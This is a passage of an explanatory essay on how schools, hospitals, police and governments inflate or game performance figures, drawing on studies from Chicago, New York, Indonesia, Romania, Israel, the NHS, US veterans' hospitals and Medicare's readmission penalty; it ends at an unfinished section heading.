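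They found cheating in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes on any one test, and in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four tests that pupils took each year, depending on where they set the thresholds. They summarise this as at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year, or about 200.

Several checks support the estimate. When Jacob and Levitt assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating. Among the classes with the largest reading gains, those with ordinary answers kept 81 per cent of their extra gain a year later, while those with the most suspicious answers kept less than 13 per cent. Pupils with suspicious answers in one year were hardly more likely to have them the next, which makes copying between pupils an unlikely explanation.

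### Incentives, opportunity and undetected cheating

Cheating rose after Chicago's 1996 reforms, mainly in weak classes. In a class one standard deviation below average, the threat of school probation raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, even though the city had never replaced an elementary school's staff under that policy. The rule that pupils needed a minimum score to move up a grade raised the rate by about 0.65 points. These increases are large relative to the overall cheating rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

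Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Third-grade teachers, the only ones who could give the test to their own pupils, were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed the answers to two different tests.

To find out how much cheating their method missed, Jacob and Levitt simulated it by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected fewer than 4 per cent of the classes. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it detected more than half, but only a little over a third if they scattered the corrections. With nine corrections for every pupil, it detected about 90 per cent. It would also wrongly flag nearly 40 per cent of honest teachers whose classes made the same gain, although gains that large occurred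 in only about one class in 1,000.

The method is also unlikely to detect a teacher who allows extra time. Jacob and Levitt deliberately excluded another apparently common practice, teachers filling in blank answers at random. This is hard to prove, because a teacher could say the pupils had learned to guess "C" whenever they ran out of time.

### The 2002 retest

Chicago already retested about 100 classrooms a year. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three or four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely. In 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran the city's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose the classrooms. They did not yet have the following year's scores, so they relied on current gains and answer patterns. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms in five groups. A typical pupil gains about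 15 points in a year.

| Group | Classrooms | Reading: gain since 2001 | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain since 2001 | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
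| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

On a retest within a few weeks, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress in reading. Their remaining gain of 12.6 points was slightly below the city average. Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of their gains. Pupils knew that the retest would not affect them, but the two comparison groups scored nearly as well as before, so low effort cannot explain the large falls elsewhere.

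The results in mathematics were less clear, partly because the city retested suspected classrooms on all three mathematics sections even if only one had looked suspicious. The statistical method would not have selected any of the four classrooms that anonymous callers had reported, yet their scores fell too. Tip-offs may reveal cheating that the method misses, though four classrooms are too few to be sure.

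The retest also helped show which signs deserve the most weight. Classes in the top 1 per cent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than other classes. Identical blocks of answers predicted much smaller falls, though they are the most striking sign. Correlation concentrated in a few questions predicted almost nothing.

The city investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen particularly far, partly by checking their answer sheets for erasures. Jacob and Levitt expected the city to discipline a substantial number of staff. They knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

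The budget covered retests in at most 120 of nearly 7,000 classrooms, so the city could not retest many that looked just as suspicious. Principals resisted retests of many classrooms in one school, and the city limited the number. A few principals and parents refused altogether. These limits made it harder to study cheating organised by school administrators, although the retest found evidence of it in at least two schools. Retesting also does little about coaching, since pupils drilled for the Iowa test should do well on another version of it.

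### New York's Regents exams

After a 2009 cheating scandal in Atlanta's schools, a grand jury indicted the city's former superintendent in 2013. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) mention Atlanta as an example of outright cheating, but they studied a practice that had become routine in New York.

To earn a Regents diploma, high school pupils in New York had to score at least 65 out of 100 on the state's Regents exams in each of five core subjects. The pass mark was 55 for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers, including the essays. State rules also required mathematics and science papers that scored from 60 to 64 to be marked again. The rule was meant to improve accuracy, but because it covered narrow fails and not narrow passes, it made errors more likely to be corrected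 in the pupil's favour.

Dee and colleagues found from bunching in the scores that teachers had raised about 6 per cent of all core-subject papers to a pass mark between 2004 and 2010. Andrews (2016), in *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam*, notes that pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the history exam, and five times as likely in English.

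The evidence does not support the idea that pressure on schools led teachers to inflate scores. In 2001 and 2002, before the No Child Left Behind Act took effect, teachers were raising about 60 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, compared with 42 per cent after both the law and the city's own school grades were in place. The rates were almost the same in schools that met the law's targets and schools that missed them. In an experiment that offered bonuses partly for Regents results, schools with the bonus inflated slightly fewer marginal scores than schools without it. Teachers also raised scores on optional exams that pupils did not need for graduation.

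Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers added points to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become a norm. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, since they had no data on who marked each paper. It is consistent with two of their findings. The habit persisted most in subjects where a school kept the same teachers, and pupils with poor behaviour or attendance were less likely to get the extra points. In Chicago, by contrast, cheating increased when schools and pupils had more to lose. Ending sanctions on schools might therefore have reduced cheating in Chicago but would probably have done little in New York.

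Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. That May the state banned schools from re-marking papers after seeing the final score, and it later decided to stop teachers marking their own pupils' exams. New York City tried central marking at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all schools by June 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised to a pass.

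| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed most of the inflation, and central marking removed the rest. Nobody tried central marking without the ban, so the effect of central marking alone is unknown.

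Dee and colleagues estimate that having a score raised to a pass made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, so honest marking left some without a diploma. But a raised score also made pupils about 10 points less likely to meet the exam requirements for an advanced diploma, apparently because they moved on without a good grasp of the basics. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed studied further and retook the exam. The first-time pass rate in the affected range of scores fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who had passed within two years fell by only 11, and more pupils in that range eventually scored 70 or above.

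Central marking took away teachers' opportunity to falsify scores, but the pass mark stayed the same, and one point could still decide whether a pupil graduated. Schools could also still coach pupils for the exam.

### Computer-based exams in Indonesia

Cheating was much more common in Indonesia's national exams than in Chicago. In some schools, pupils bought answer sheets or got them from teachers, and teachers reportedly corrected answers before sending papers for marking. In 2015 the education ministry began calculating an "integrity index" from answer patterns, using methods similar to those in Chicago. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the index flagged a third of junior secondary schools, compared with about 5 per cent of classrooms in Chicago.

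Several milder measures had already failed to stop the cheating. The ministry had increased the number of different exam booklets in each room from two to 20. Teachers from other schools supervised the exams, a safeguard Jacob and Levitt had recommended for the United States. When the ministry sent the integrity index to district governments without attaching penalties, most schools' figures barely changed over the following year. Local officials had little reason to act, because high scores brought their districts prestige.

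From 2015 the ministry moved the exams onto computers. Each pupil received a different set of questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so stolen answer sheets and copying from a neighbour no longer helped. The computer marked the answers and sent them in encrypted form to the ministry, so teachers had no chance to correct them. The programme began with 40 junior secondary schools and covered 78 per cent of all such schools by 2019.

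Berkhout and colleagues compared schools that switched to computer-based exams between 2017 and 2019 with schools that still used paper. Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in the first year after the switch. The fall was steeper in schools the index had flagged, and having a computer lab made little difference, so unfamiliarity with computers explains little of the fall.

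Schools that still used paper tests also seem to have cheated less as others nearby switched to computers. For every 10 percentage points of a district's schools that switched, the integrity index of the remaining schools rose by about one point out of 100. Illicit answer sheets may have become harder to get, or supervisors from schools that could no longer cheat may have become stricter with other schools.

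The new scores changed which areas appeared to need help. Under the old exams, schools in the poorest fifth of districts, measured by household spending, scored only 0.5 points below those in the richest fifth. In the schools' first year of computer-based testing, the gap was 6.2 points. In districts that switched completely, a district's rank in 2015 was almost unrelated to its rank in 2019.

The annual cost of running the exams fell from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million because the ministry no longer printed and distributed so many papers. But the computers, servers and internet connections required a large initial investment. Officials hoped to include every school by 2019, but Ompusunggu and Gunawan (2018), in *Schools lack computers for computer based exams*, reported a shortage of equipment. Some schools had to borrow a neighbour's computers, and more than a fifth of junior secondary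 schools still used paper in 2019.

It is less clear whether pupils learned more once computer-based exams prevented cheating. An earlier version of the research, *From Cheating to Learning?*, reported that scores recovered within two years, possibly because schools had turned their attention to teaching. The 2024 version found no evidence of improvement within three years. The government abolished the national exams in 2020, so researchers could not follow the scores for longer.

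### Cameras in Romania

Romania's Baccalaureate, the exam at the end of high school, largely decides who goes to university. Pupils commonly paid into a collection for the supervisors, who then let them cheat. Richer families could also pay examiners privately for a higher mark. After a scandal over the 2010 exam, the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and said pupils caught cheating could not retake the exam for at least a year. It also asked counties to install cameras, which 25 of the 42 did in 2011. Cameras became compulsory in 2012.

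Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, used this difference in timing to separate the effect of cameras from that of the threats. Cameras reduced the chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points and overall scores by 0.31 standard deviations. Results also fell sharply in counties without cameras, so the threats probably worked too, although this is less certain because they applied in every county, which left no comparison group. As a check, Borcan and colleagues looked at the oral Romanian exam and found no fall in scores there. That exam no longer counted towards the overall mark, so nobody had a reason to pay a bribe for it.

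Cameras in exam rooms could not record private payments to examiners. Borcan and colleagues found that the gap between poor and better-off pupils widened, even after allowing for differences in ability, although they had expected poor pupils to gain from less corruption. Poor pupils also became less likely to enter an elite university. One possible reason is that the cameras stopped the cheap, shared form of bribery but not the expensive form, which better-off pupils could afford.

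The Romanian counties without cameras in 2011 blamed a lack of money, and they were poorer on average. The cameras did not cover the marking of papers, which New York dealt with by marking centrally. Indonesia's computers protected both the exam room and the marking, but that is easier with multiple-choice questions than with essays.

### Teachers' rule-breaking and pupils' cheating in Israel

Falsified grades may also affect pupils' behaviour. In *When Teachers Break the Rules*, Lavy and Shayo (2026) studied Israel's matriculation exams. A pupil's final mark in a subject is the average of a school grade and a score on a national exam marked by two outside examiners. The education ministry compares the two and penalises schools and teachers when the average gap is large. Lavy and Shayo treated large, systematic gaps as a sign that a teacher had broken the grading rules.

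The study used each teacher's gap from the previous year and compared the same pupil's conduct in subjects with different teachers, so a pupil who is generally dishonest, or whom supervisors watch more closely, should not distort the result. Pupils were more likely to cheat in the national exam if their teacher had a record of grading too harshly. These pupils may have learned that rules could be broken, or wanted to get back at the teacher.

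Generous grading also made pupils in mixed communities more likely to cheat. In close-knit communities, which Lavy and Shayo identified by measures such as shared surnames, pupils with generous teachers cheated less, perhaps to return the favour. The study counts only cheating that supervisors and examiners noticed, but it suggests that inflated grades can do harm beyond the inaccurate mark.

Pupils cheated less in schools that the ministry had penalised the year before, so the sanctions may deter pupils as well as teachers. But Lavy and Shayo suggest that the sanctions could also encourage cheating, because a pupil with a harsh teacher could cheat in the national exam partly to widen the gap between the exam score and the teacher's mark and get the teacher into trouble. The school also still sets half of the final mark, and a teacher can keep the average gap small by favouring some pupils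 and marking others down.

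## Waiting lists, crime figures and other self-reported numbers

New York and Indonesia could take exam marking away from teachers, but an outside body cannot easily record how long each hospital patient waits. Hospital staff enter the dates when a wait begins and ends and decide who is still on the list. Police officers have similar control over crime figures because they decide whether to record a complaint as a crime.

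### England's waiting lists in the early 2000s

Long waits for planned operations had been a problem in the NHS for 40 years when the star ratings began. The ratings set a maximum wait, which fell to 12 months by the end of March 2003 and to nine months a year later. According to Bevan and Hood, English hospitals reported in March 2003 that almost nobody on their lists had waited more than 12 months. The share who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, and reported waits in all three had generally not improved.

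Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The share of patients waiting a long time fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, though the size of the difference depended on which figures they used.

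Hospitals do not appear to have achieved this by neglecting other patients. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), the same researchers also compared English hospitals under more and less pressure from the targets. They found no sign that hospitals had moved effort away from less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health. Both studies depend on data that hospitals supplied, but together they make a good case that most of the improvement was real.

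Some of the lists were false, however. Bevan and Hood describe a 2001 National Audit Office report which found that nine NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Some came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, but others looked deliberate. Five of the nine cases emerged only after outside pressure. Three trusts had been altering their lists for about three years or more, so the practice began before the star ratings and cannot by itself explain the improvement that followed them. The Audit Commission's spot checks in 2002 also found a few cases of deliberate misreporting.

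The worst documented harm came from a target that a large hospital met honestly. The hospital had to see new eye patients within a maximum time, and it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect. A national study of average outcomes could easily miss the harm, because 25 patients in one department would hardly change the average.

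### Veterans' hospitals in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. By the early 2010s its goal was to see patients within 14 days of the date they wanted. In 2014 whistle-blowers alleged that the department's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, was hiding long waits and that patients had died while waiting.

The department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 new patients. Phoenix had reported that they waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment and that 43 per cent waited more than 14 days. The inspector general found that they had waited 115 days on average, and that about 84 per cent had waited more than 14 days.

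Staff had lowered the recorded waits in two main ways. They left patients off the official electronic waiting list, and the inspector general identified about 1,700 of these patients in the first weeks of the investigation. They also found the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient had wanted, which reduced the recorded wait to zero. Waiting times counted towards managers' pay rises and awards.

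The inspector general's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices at the Phoenix VA Health Care System* (2014), identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. It did not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. The problem extended beyond Phoenix. In the department's own national audit, 13 per cent of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. The department then dropped the 14-day goal from employees' performance plans.

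### How cases leave the English waiting list

England's current standard is that 92 per cent of cases on the waiting list for planned treatment should have waited no more than 18 weeks. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) shows that the share was 94.2 per cent in March 2013 and 57.2 per cent in March 2024. The Labour government elected that year promised to meet the standard again by 2029, with an interim target of 65 per cent for March 2026.

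The list counts "pathways", one for each referral, so a patient waiting for two unrelated treatments appears twice. In March 2026 there were 7.1 million pathways for about 6 million people. The clock on a pathway stops when treatment starts, but it also stops if the patient declines treatment or dies, or if a doctor decides to monitor the condition or not to treat it.

Until 2015 hospitals also had targets for how long patients had waited by the time they were treated, so treating somebody who had already waited 20 weeks made a hospital's results worse. The current standard covers only patients who are still waiting, so a hospital improves its result by treating that person or by taking them off the list for any other reason.

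Hospitals do need to remove some cases. In what is called validation, staff look for duplicate entries, patients who have already had their treatment and patients who no longer need it. NHS England paid for extra validation in 2025/26. The health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in a written answer, *Surgery* (2026), that hospitals received £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline. A hospital therefore earned nothing extra for checking a record and finding that the patient still needed treatment.

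The payments came to £32.5 million over the year, according to *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a document that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator. At £33 each, that would pay for about 986,000 extra clock stops. The government told MPs that it held no central count of cases removed through validation. Its only estimate was that a concentrated effort between April and June 2025 had led to about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier. Under national guidance, a doctor must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to whoever referred them, and the patient must be sent a letter. Ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals followed this guidance.

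Mistakenly removing a patient from a waiting list can improve a hospital's result twice. Suppose 65 of the 100 patients on a list have waited less than 18 weeks. If the hospital wrongly removes one of the other 35, the share rises to 65 out of 99, or 65.7 per cent. If the family doctor then refers the patient again and the hospital counts the wait from the new referral, the patient rejoins the list as someone who has waited less than 18 weeks, and the share rises to 66 out of 100.

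### What unreported removals measure

Much of the argument about the English list has concerned "unreported removals". NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* defines these as

list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

The result is whatever remains unexplained after counting the reported arrivals and departures. The figures for March 2026 show how it works.

| March 2026 | Pathways |
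|---|---|
| Waiting at the start of the month | 7.22 million |
| New pathways | 1.95 million |
| Completed pathways | 1.71 million |
| Expected at the end of the month | 7.46 million |
| Reported at the end of the month | 7.11 million |
| Unreported removals | 0.35 million |

On the reported arrivals and completions alone, the list would have grown by about 240,000. It fell by about 110,000 instead.

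Unreported removals often result from late recording. Hospitals must submit each month's figures within 13 working days. If staff discover afterwards that a patient had started treatment in an earlier month, they take the patient off the current list, but the treatment does not appear in the latest count of completed pathways. Deleting a duplicate or removing a patient who missed a first appointment has the same effect. An error in the number of new pathways would also change the total.

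In another written answer, *NHS* (2026), Smyth said that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025/26, of which 3.18 million, or nearly 15 per cent, were unreported removals. The 3.18 million removals cannot be treated as a count of people wrongly denied treatment, and neither can any fixed share of them. They also do not measure validation, because a hospital that validates a record promptly can report the case as completed. The £33 fee rewarded extra clock stops, so some improper removals could be among the completed pathways, and a search of unreported removals would miss them.

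NHS England has some information about the reasons for unreported removals from a separate set of patient records. Of 113,000 such removals in 2025 with a valid reason code, 49 per cent were made because the patient had started treatment and 23 per cent because of a decision not to treat, compared with 50 and 29 per cent of reported completions. Another 11 per cent of the unreported removals were patients who had missed their first appointment, compared with 1 per cent of the completions.

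These figures suggest that many unreported removals are ordinary completions, but the records with a reason code are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the total. As a broader check, NHS England linked the removals to hospital records. At least 73 per cent of unreported removals involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions. The other 27 per cent of unreported removals would be at most about 860,000 pathways a year. They include duplicates and missed appointments, and nobody has established how many of these patients still needed care.

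Patients can also drop off a waiting list without anyone trying to improve the figures. Watson and Fisher (2025) explain in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that referrals without an appointment can sit on a separate electronic list, which removes them automatically if nobody acts within 180 days. They could not tell whether such cases add to the unreported removals or never reach the official figures. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, examines the risk to patients who drop off lists in this referral system.

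### The 65 per cent target in March 2026

Hospitals met the interim target in March 2026, when 65.3 per cent of cases had been waiting 18 weeks or less, up from 62.6 per cent in February. The Independent's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients* (2026) reported that unreported removals rose from 261,553 in February to 351,835 in March. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* cited experts who attributed most of the month's improvement to this record number.

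That explanation fits the size of the list better than it fits the percentage. If March had had the same number of unreported removals as February, the list would have fallen by about 20,000 instead of 110,000. March was a longer month, so it may be fairer to use February's rate, when unreported removals made up 14.7 per cent of all removals. At that rate, March would have had about 57,000 fewer unreported removals, equal to about half of the fall.

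The effect on the percentage depends on how long the removed patients had waited. If the 90,000 extra cases had all waited over 18 weeks and had stayed on the list, the result would have been about 64.5 per cent, and hospitals would have missed the target. If their waits were typical of the list, the result would still have been 65.3 per cent. Even if all had waited over 18 weeks, their removal would account for less than a third of the month's rise of 2.7 points. Hospitals may also have chosen more long-waiting patients for their usual removals, which this calculation does not include.

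Extra treatment probably contributed too. The government had given hospitals £120 million since January to help reach the target. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) notes that such "sprints" often involve extra evening and weekend clinics, and warns that hospitals may not be able to sustain them. Over the whole year, completed pathways per working day rose by 3.2 per cent and new ones by 3.0 per cent.

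Estimates for longer periods depend on what is being measured. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributed about 17 per cent of the list's change in direction since Labour took office to an increase in unreported removals, and the rest to more clinical activity. By the same analysis, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their earlier level. The increase therefore accounts for two-thirds of the net fall. This share is larger because most of the extra clinical activity went on keeping up with new referrals.

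Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records a Commons debate in which an opposition spokesman said that 350,000 people had left the list "with no treatment". The figures do not support this, because they count pathways rather than people, and many of those patients had probably started treatment. Smyth replied that over 85 per cent of removals resulted from patient care and that the rate of unreported removals was no different from before. That rate was 17.1 per cent in March, higher than in recent months but almost the same as the pre-pandemic average. However, the 85 per cent covers all completed pathways, and only about half of the completions with a known reason were due to the start of treatment. Many of the other patients would have seen a specialist before leaving the list.

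The Office for Statistics Regulation had reviewed the figures in March. Its report, *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), concluded that they still met its code of practice but that the public needed a clearer account of unreported removals. In a later reply to Andrew, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) said that the statistics only partly answered MPs' questions. They did not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who later returned to the list. By then, NHS England had begun publishing the monthly number of unreported removals. According to its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, it planned to analyse the reasons for them in more depth in summer and autumn 2026, while working with hospitals to improve their records.

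Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reported that the list grew again in April, after the deadline. *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (Turner, 2026) put it at 7.37 million by August. The share of patients waiting 18 weeks or less was still around 65 per cent in October, so the March result was more than a one-month spike. But *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reported a Health Foundation projection that by 2029 it would take 35 weeks, not 18, to treat 92 per cent of patients.

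The standard also still covers only the wait for a first treatment. In the Commons debate, an MP asked about women waiting for follow-up care, such as breast reconstruction after a mastectomy, and Smyth said the government had no plans for new targets. Follow-up care therefore remains as vulnerable to delay as it was for the eye patients in the early 2000s.

### Police-recorded crime

Police crime figures, unlike hospital waiting lists, can be checked against an independent survey. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks tens of thousands of people each year whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they did not report. Between 2006/07 and 2011/12, comparable offences fell by 17 per cent in the survey but by 33 per cent in police records. Crime was probably falling, but the police figures seemed to overstate the fall.

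In 2014 a House of Commons committee published *Caught Red-Handed*, a report on police crime figures. James Patrick, a serving London police officer, had told MPs that colleagues recorded serious offences as lesser ones to improve their results. The committee blamed numerical targets for encouraging this and called on police forces to stop using targets for recorded crime. The government had abolished its national targets in 2010, but some local police authorities and forces had kept or created their own. During the inquiry, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the police figures' status as approved national statistics.

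The police inspectorate then compared victims' reports with officers' records in all 43 forces. *Crime-Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Inspectors also checked a sample of cancelled crime records and found that officers had wrongly cancelled about a fifth of them, including over 200 rapes.

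Targets were only part of the explanation. Some staff told the inspectors that performance pressure had distorted their decisions, but the inspectors also found poor supervision and officers who did not understand the recording rules. A burglary target would not explain why officers failed to record so many sexual offences, either.

Recording improved after the inspectorate began checking each force and publishing the results. The estimated share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from about 80 per cent to just over 92 per cent in later inspections. Recorded violence increased sharply, largely because officers were recording more of what victims told them, and the survey showed no comparable rise. A force that recorded crime more honestly therefore appeared to have rising crime, and anyone judging it by recorded crime alone would have penalised it for improving.

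### The COVID testing target

On 2 April 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, set a target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month. The country was then carrying out roughly 10,000 a day. On 1 May Hancock announced that the total for the last day of April was 122,347.

About 40,000 of these were kits that the government had posted to people's homes or sent to places such as hospitals and care homes. It counted them when it sent them out, before anyone had used them, and some might never be returned. Without them the total was about 82,000, below the target but about eight times the level at the start of the month. Even with these kits included, the daily total fell below 100,000 within a few days.

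The government had set the target, chosen how to count the tests and announced the result. David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to Hancock in June that the aim seemed to be to show "the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding". He also complained that the figures did not show how many people had taken a test, which mattered more for tracking the epidemic than the number of kits mailed out.

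## The US readmission penalty and patients moved outside the measure

A hospital can keep honest records and still improve its figures by treating patients in ways the indicator doesn't count. Since October 2012, Medicare's penalty for high readmission rates has given many US hospitals a strong reason to do this. The penalty was meant to make hospitals prepare patients better for going home and coordinate their care afterwards. Penalties total about $500 million a year.

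The scheme first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and most research on it concerns these three conditions. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) reported in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* that between 2006 and 2014 the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 18.9 to 16.0 per cent after a heart attack, from 23.0 to 21.4 per cent after heart failure and from 17.4 to 16.5 per cent after pneumonia. Researchers disagree about how much of this fall came from better care and whether some patients died because of the penalty.

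### The price of one readmission

A readmission counts against the hospital that first treated the patient, even if a different hospital readmits them for a different illness. Medicare exempts a few planned returns, and a second readmission within the same 30 days adds nothing. It adjusts each hospital's rate for how ill its patients were and divides the result by the national average to get r, so a hospital with r = 1.1 has 10 per cent more readmissions than average. Gupta (2020), in the online appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, shows that the yearly penalty for each condition is approximately

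max(0, r − 1) × the hospital's Medicare revenue from that condition

A hospital at or below the average pays nothing and gets no bonus. Good results for heart attacks do not offset bad results for pneumonia. The law caps the total penalty at 3 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments, but fewer than 5 per cent of hospitals reached the cap in 2015.

The formula puts a high price on each readmission. Suppose a hospital treats N patients with heart failure, Medicare pays P for each stay, and the average readmission rate is R. An average hospital with the same patients would have N × R readmissions, so one more raises r by 1 / (N × R). The hospital's revenue from the condition is N × P. If it is already above the average, one more readmission therefore raises its penalty by

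(N × P) × 1 / (N × R) = P / R

The number of patients cancels out of the calculation. At $10,000 a stay, an extra readmission costs the hospital $50,000 if the average readmission rate is 20 per cent and about $56,000 if it is 18 per cent, or five to six times the payment for the stay. Gupta, David and Kim (2022), in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, put the cost at $40,000 to $50,000, using an average payment of about $8,000.

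For example, a hospital with 200 heart failure patients earns $2 million from them and would have 40 readmissions at the average rate. If it has 44, r is 1.1 and the penalty is $200,000. If it has 43, r is 1.075 and the penalty is $150,000. The hospital gives up the $10,000 it would have earned from the extra stay but is still $40,000 better off. Under the original rules, Medicare used three years of results at a time, so this saving would have been spread over three years of penalties.

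A hospital with 36 readmissions, by contrast, pays no penalty and would only lose income by preventing one. The penalty rises steadily from zero above the average, rather than jumping as it would at a pass mark, so a hospital far above the average saves as much for each readmission it prevents as one just above it.

Preventing readmissions through better care is difficult. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, cite an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that only 11 per cent of readmissions are potentially preventable. About two-thirds happen more than a week after the patient leaves, when the hospital has less influence. They also quote a review in which only five of 16 randomised trials of ways to prevent readmissions found a significant reduction.

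### Observation stays and emergency visits

A hospital can treat a returning patient without formally admitting them by billing the stay as "observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care. The patient may be in the same ward, under the same doctors, as admitted patients. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (2023), a commentary on the scheme, explains that a return counts as a readmission only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient care. Medicare also does not cover care in a nursing facility after an observation stay.

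*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) recalculated readmission rates for 2009 to 2015, counting observation stays both as first stays and as return stays.

| Change in the 30-day rate, in percentage points | Conditions with a penalty | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only, as Medicare counts them | −1.48 | −1.13 |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 | −0.76 |

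Counting observation stays removed more than half of the fall in readmissions for the conditions with a penalty. Under Medicare's definition, readmissions had fallen by 0.35 points more for these conditions than for others, but including observation stays eliminated this difference.

This shows that Medicare's measure overstated the improvement, but not that hospitals used observation to avoid the penalty. Wright, Parrish and colleagues found in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (2023) that observation stays rose from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent of all hospital stays for the three conditions, but also rose from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent for a comparison group without a penalty. They think a more likely cause was Medicare's payment auditors, who were challenging short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. The auditors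 identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, about seven times the readmission penalties for 2022.

Wright and colleagues also argue that hospitals would lose more than they saved by using observation to avoid penalties, because observation can cut the payment for a stay by more than 75 per cent. Their argument compares the lost income with the average hospital's whole penalty, and it seems wrong for a single patient. A hospital with an above-average readmission rate would give up about $7,500 of a $10,000 payment to avoid a penalty of about $50,000.

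The similar growth for other conditions is better evidence against widespread gaming, but it covers all hospital stays, so it could miss a change in how hospitals treated returning patients. Wright and colleagues mention one study that looked for a sudden change at the 30-day limit. It found that observation stays for heart failure were more common just before the limit than just after, though this was at hospitals that Medicare had not penalised.

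Hospitals can also treat returning patients in the emergency department and send them home. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, counted every return after about three million stays between January 2012 and September 2015. Readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges each month. Emergency visits rose by the same amount and observation stays by 0.022, so total returns rose by about one per 100 discharges over the period.

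The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the penalty caused the shift. It also begins in 2012, after much of the fall in readmissions had already happened. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that better care was keeping many more patients out of hospital. The measure also leaves out a large share of returns. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) found that emergency and observation visits made up 27 per cent of all returns at one Wisconsin medical centre between 2015 and 2023.

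### Admitting fewer returning patients

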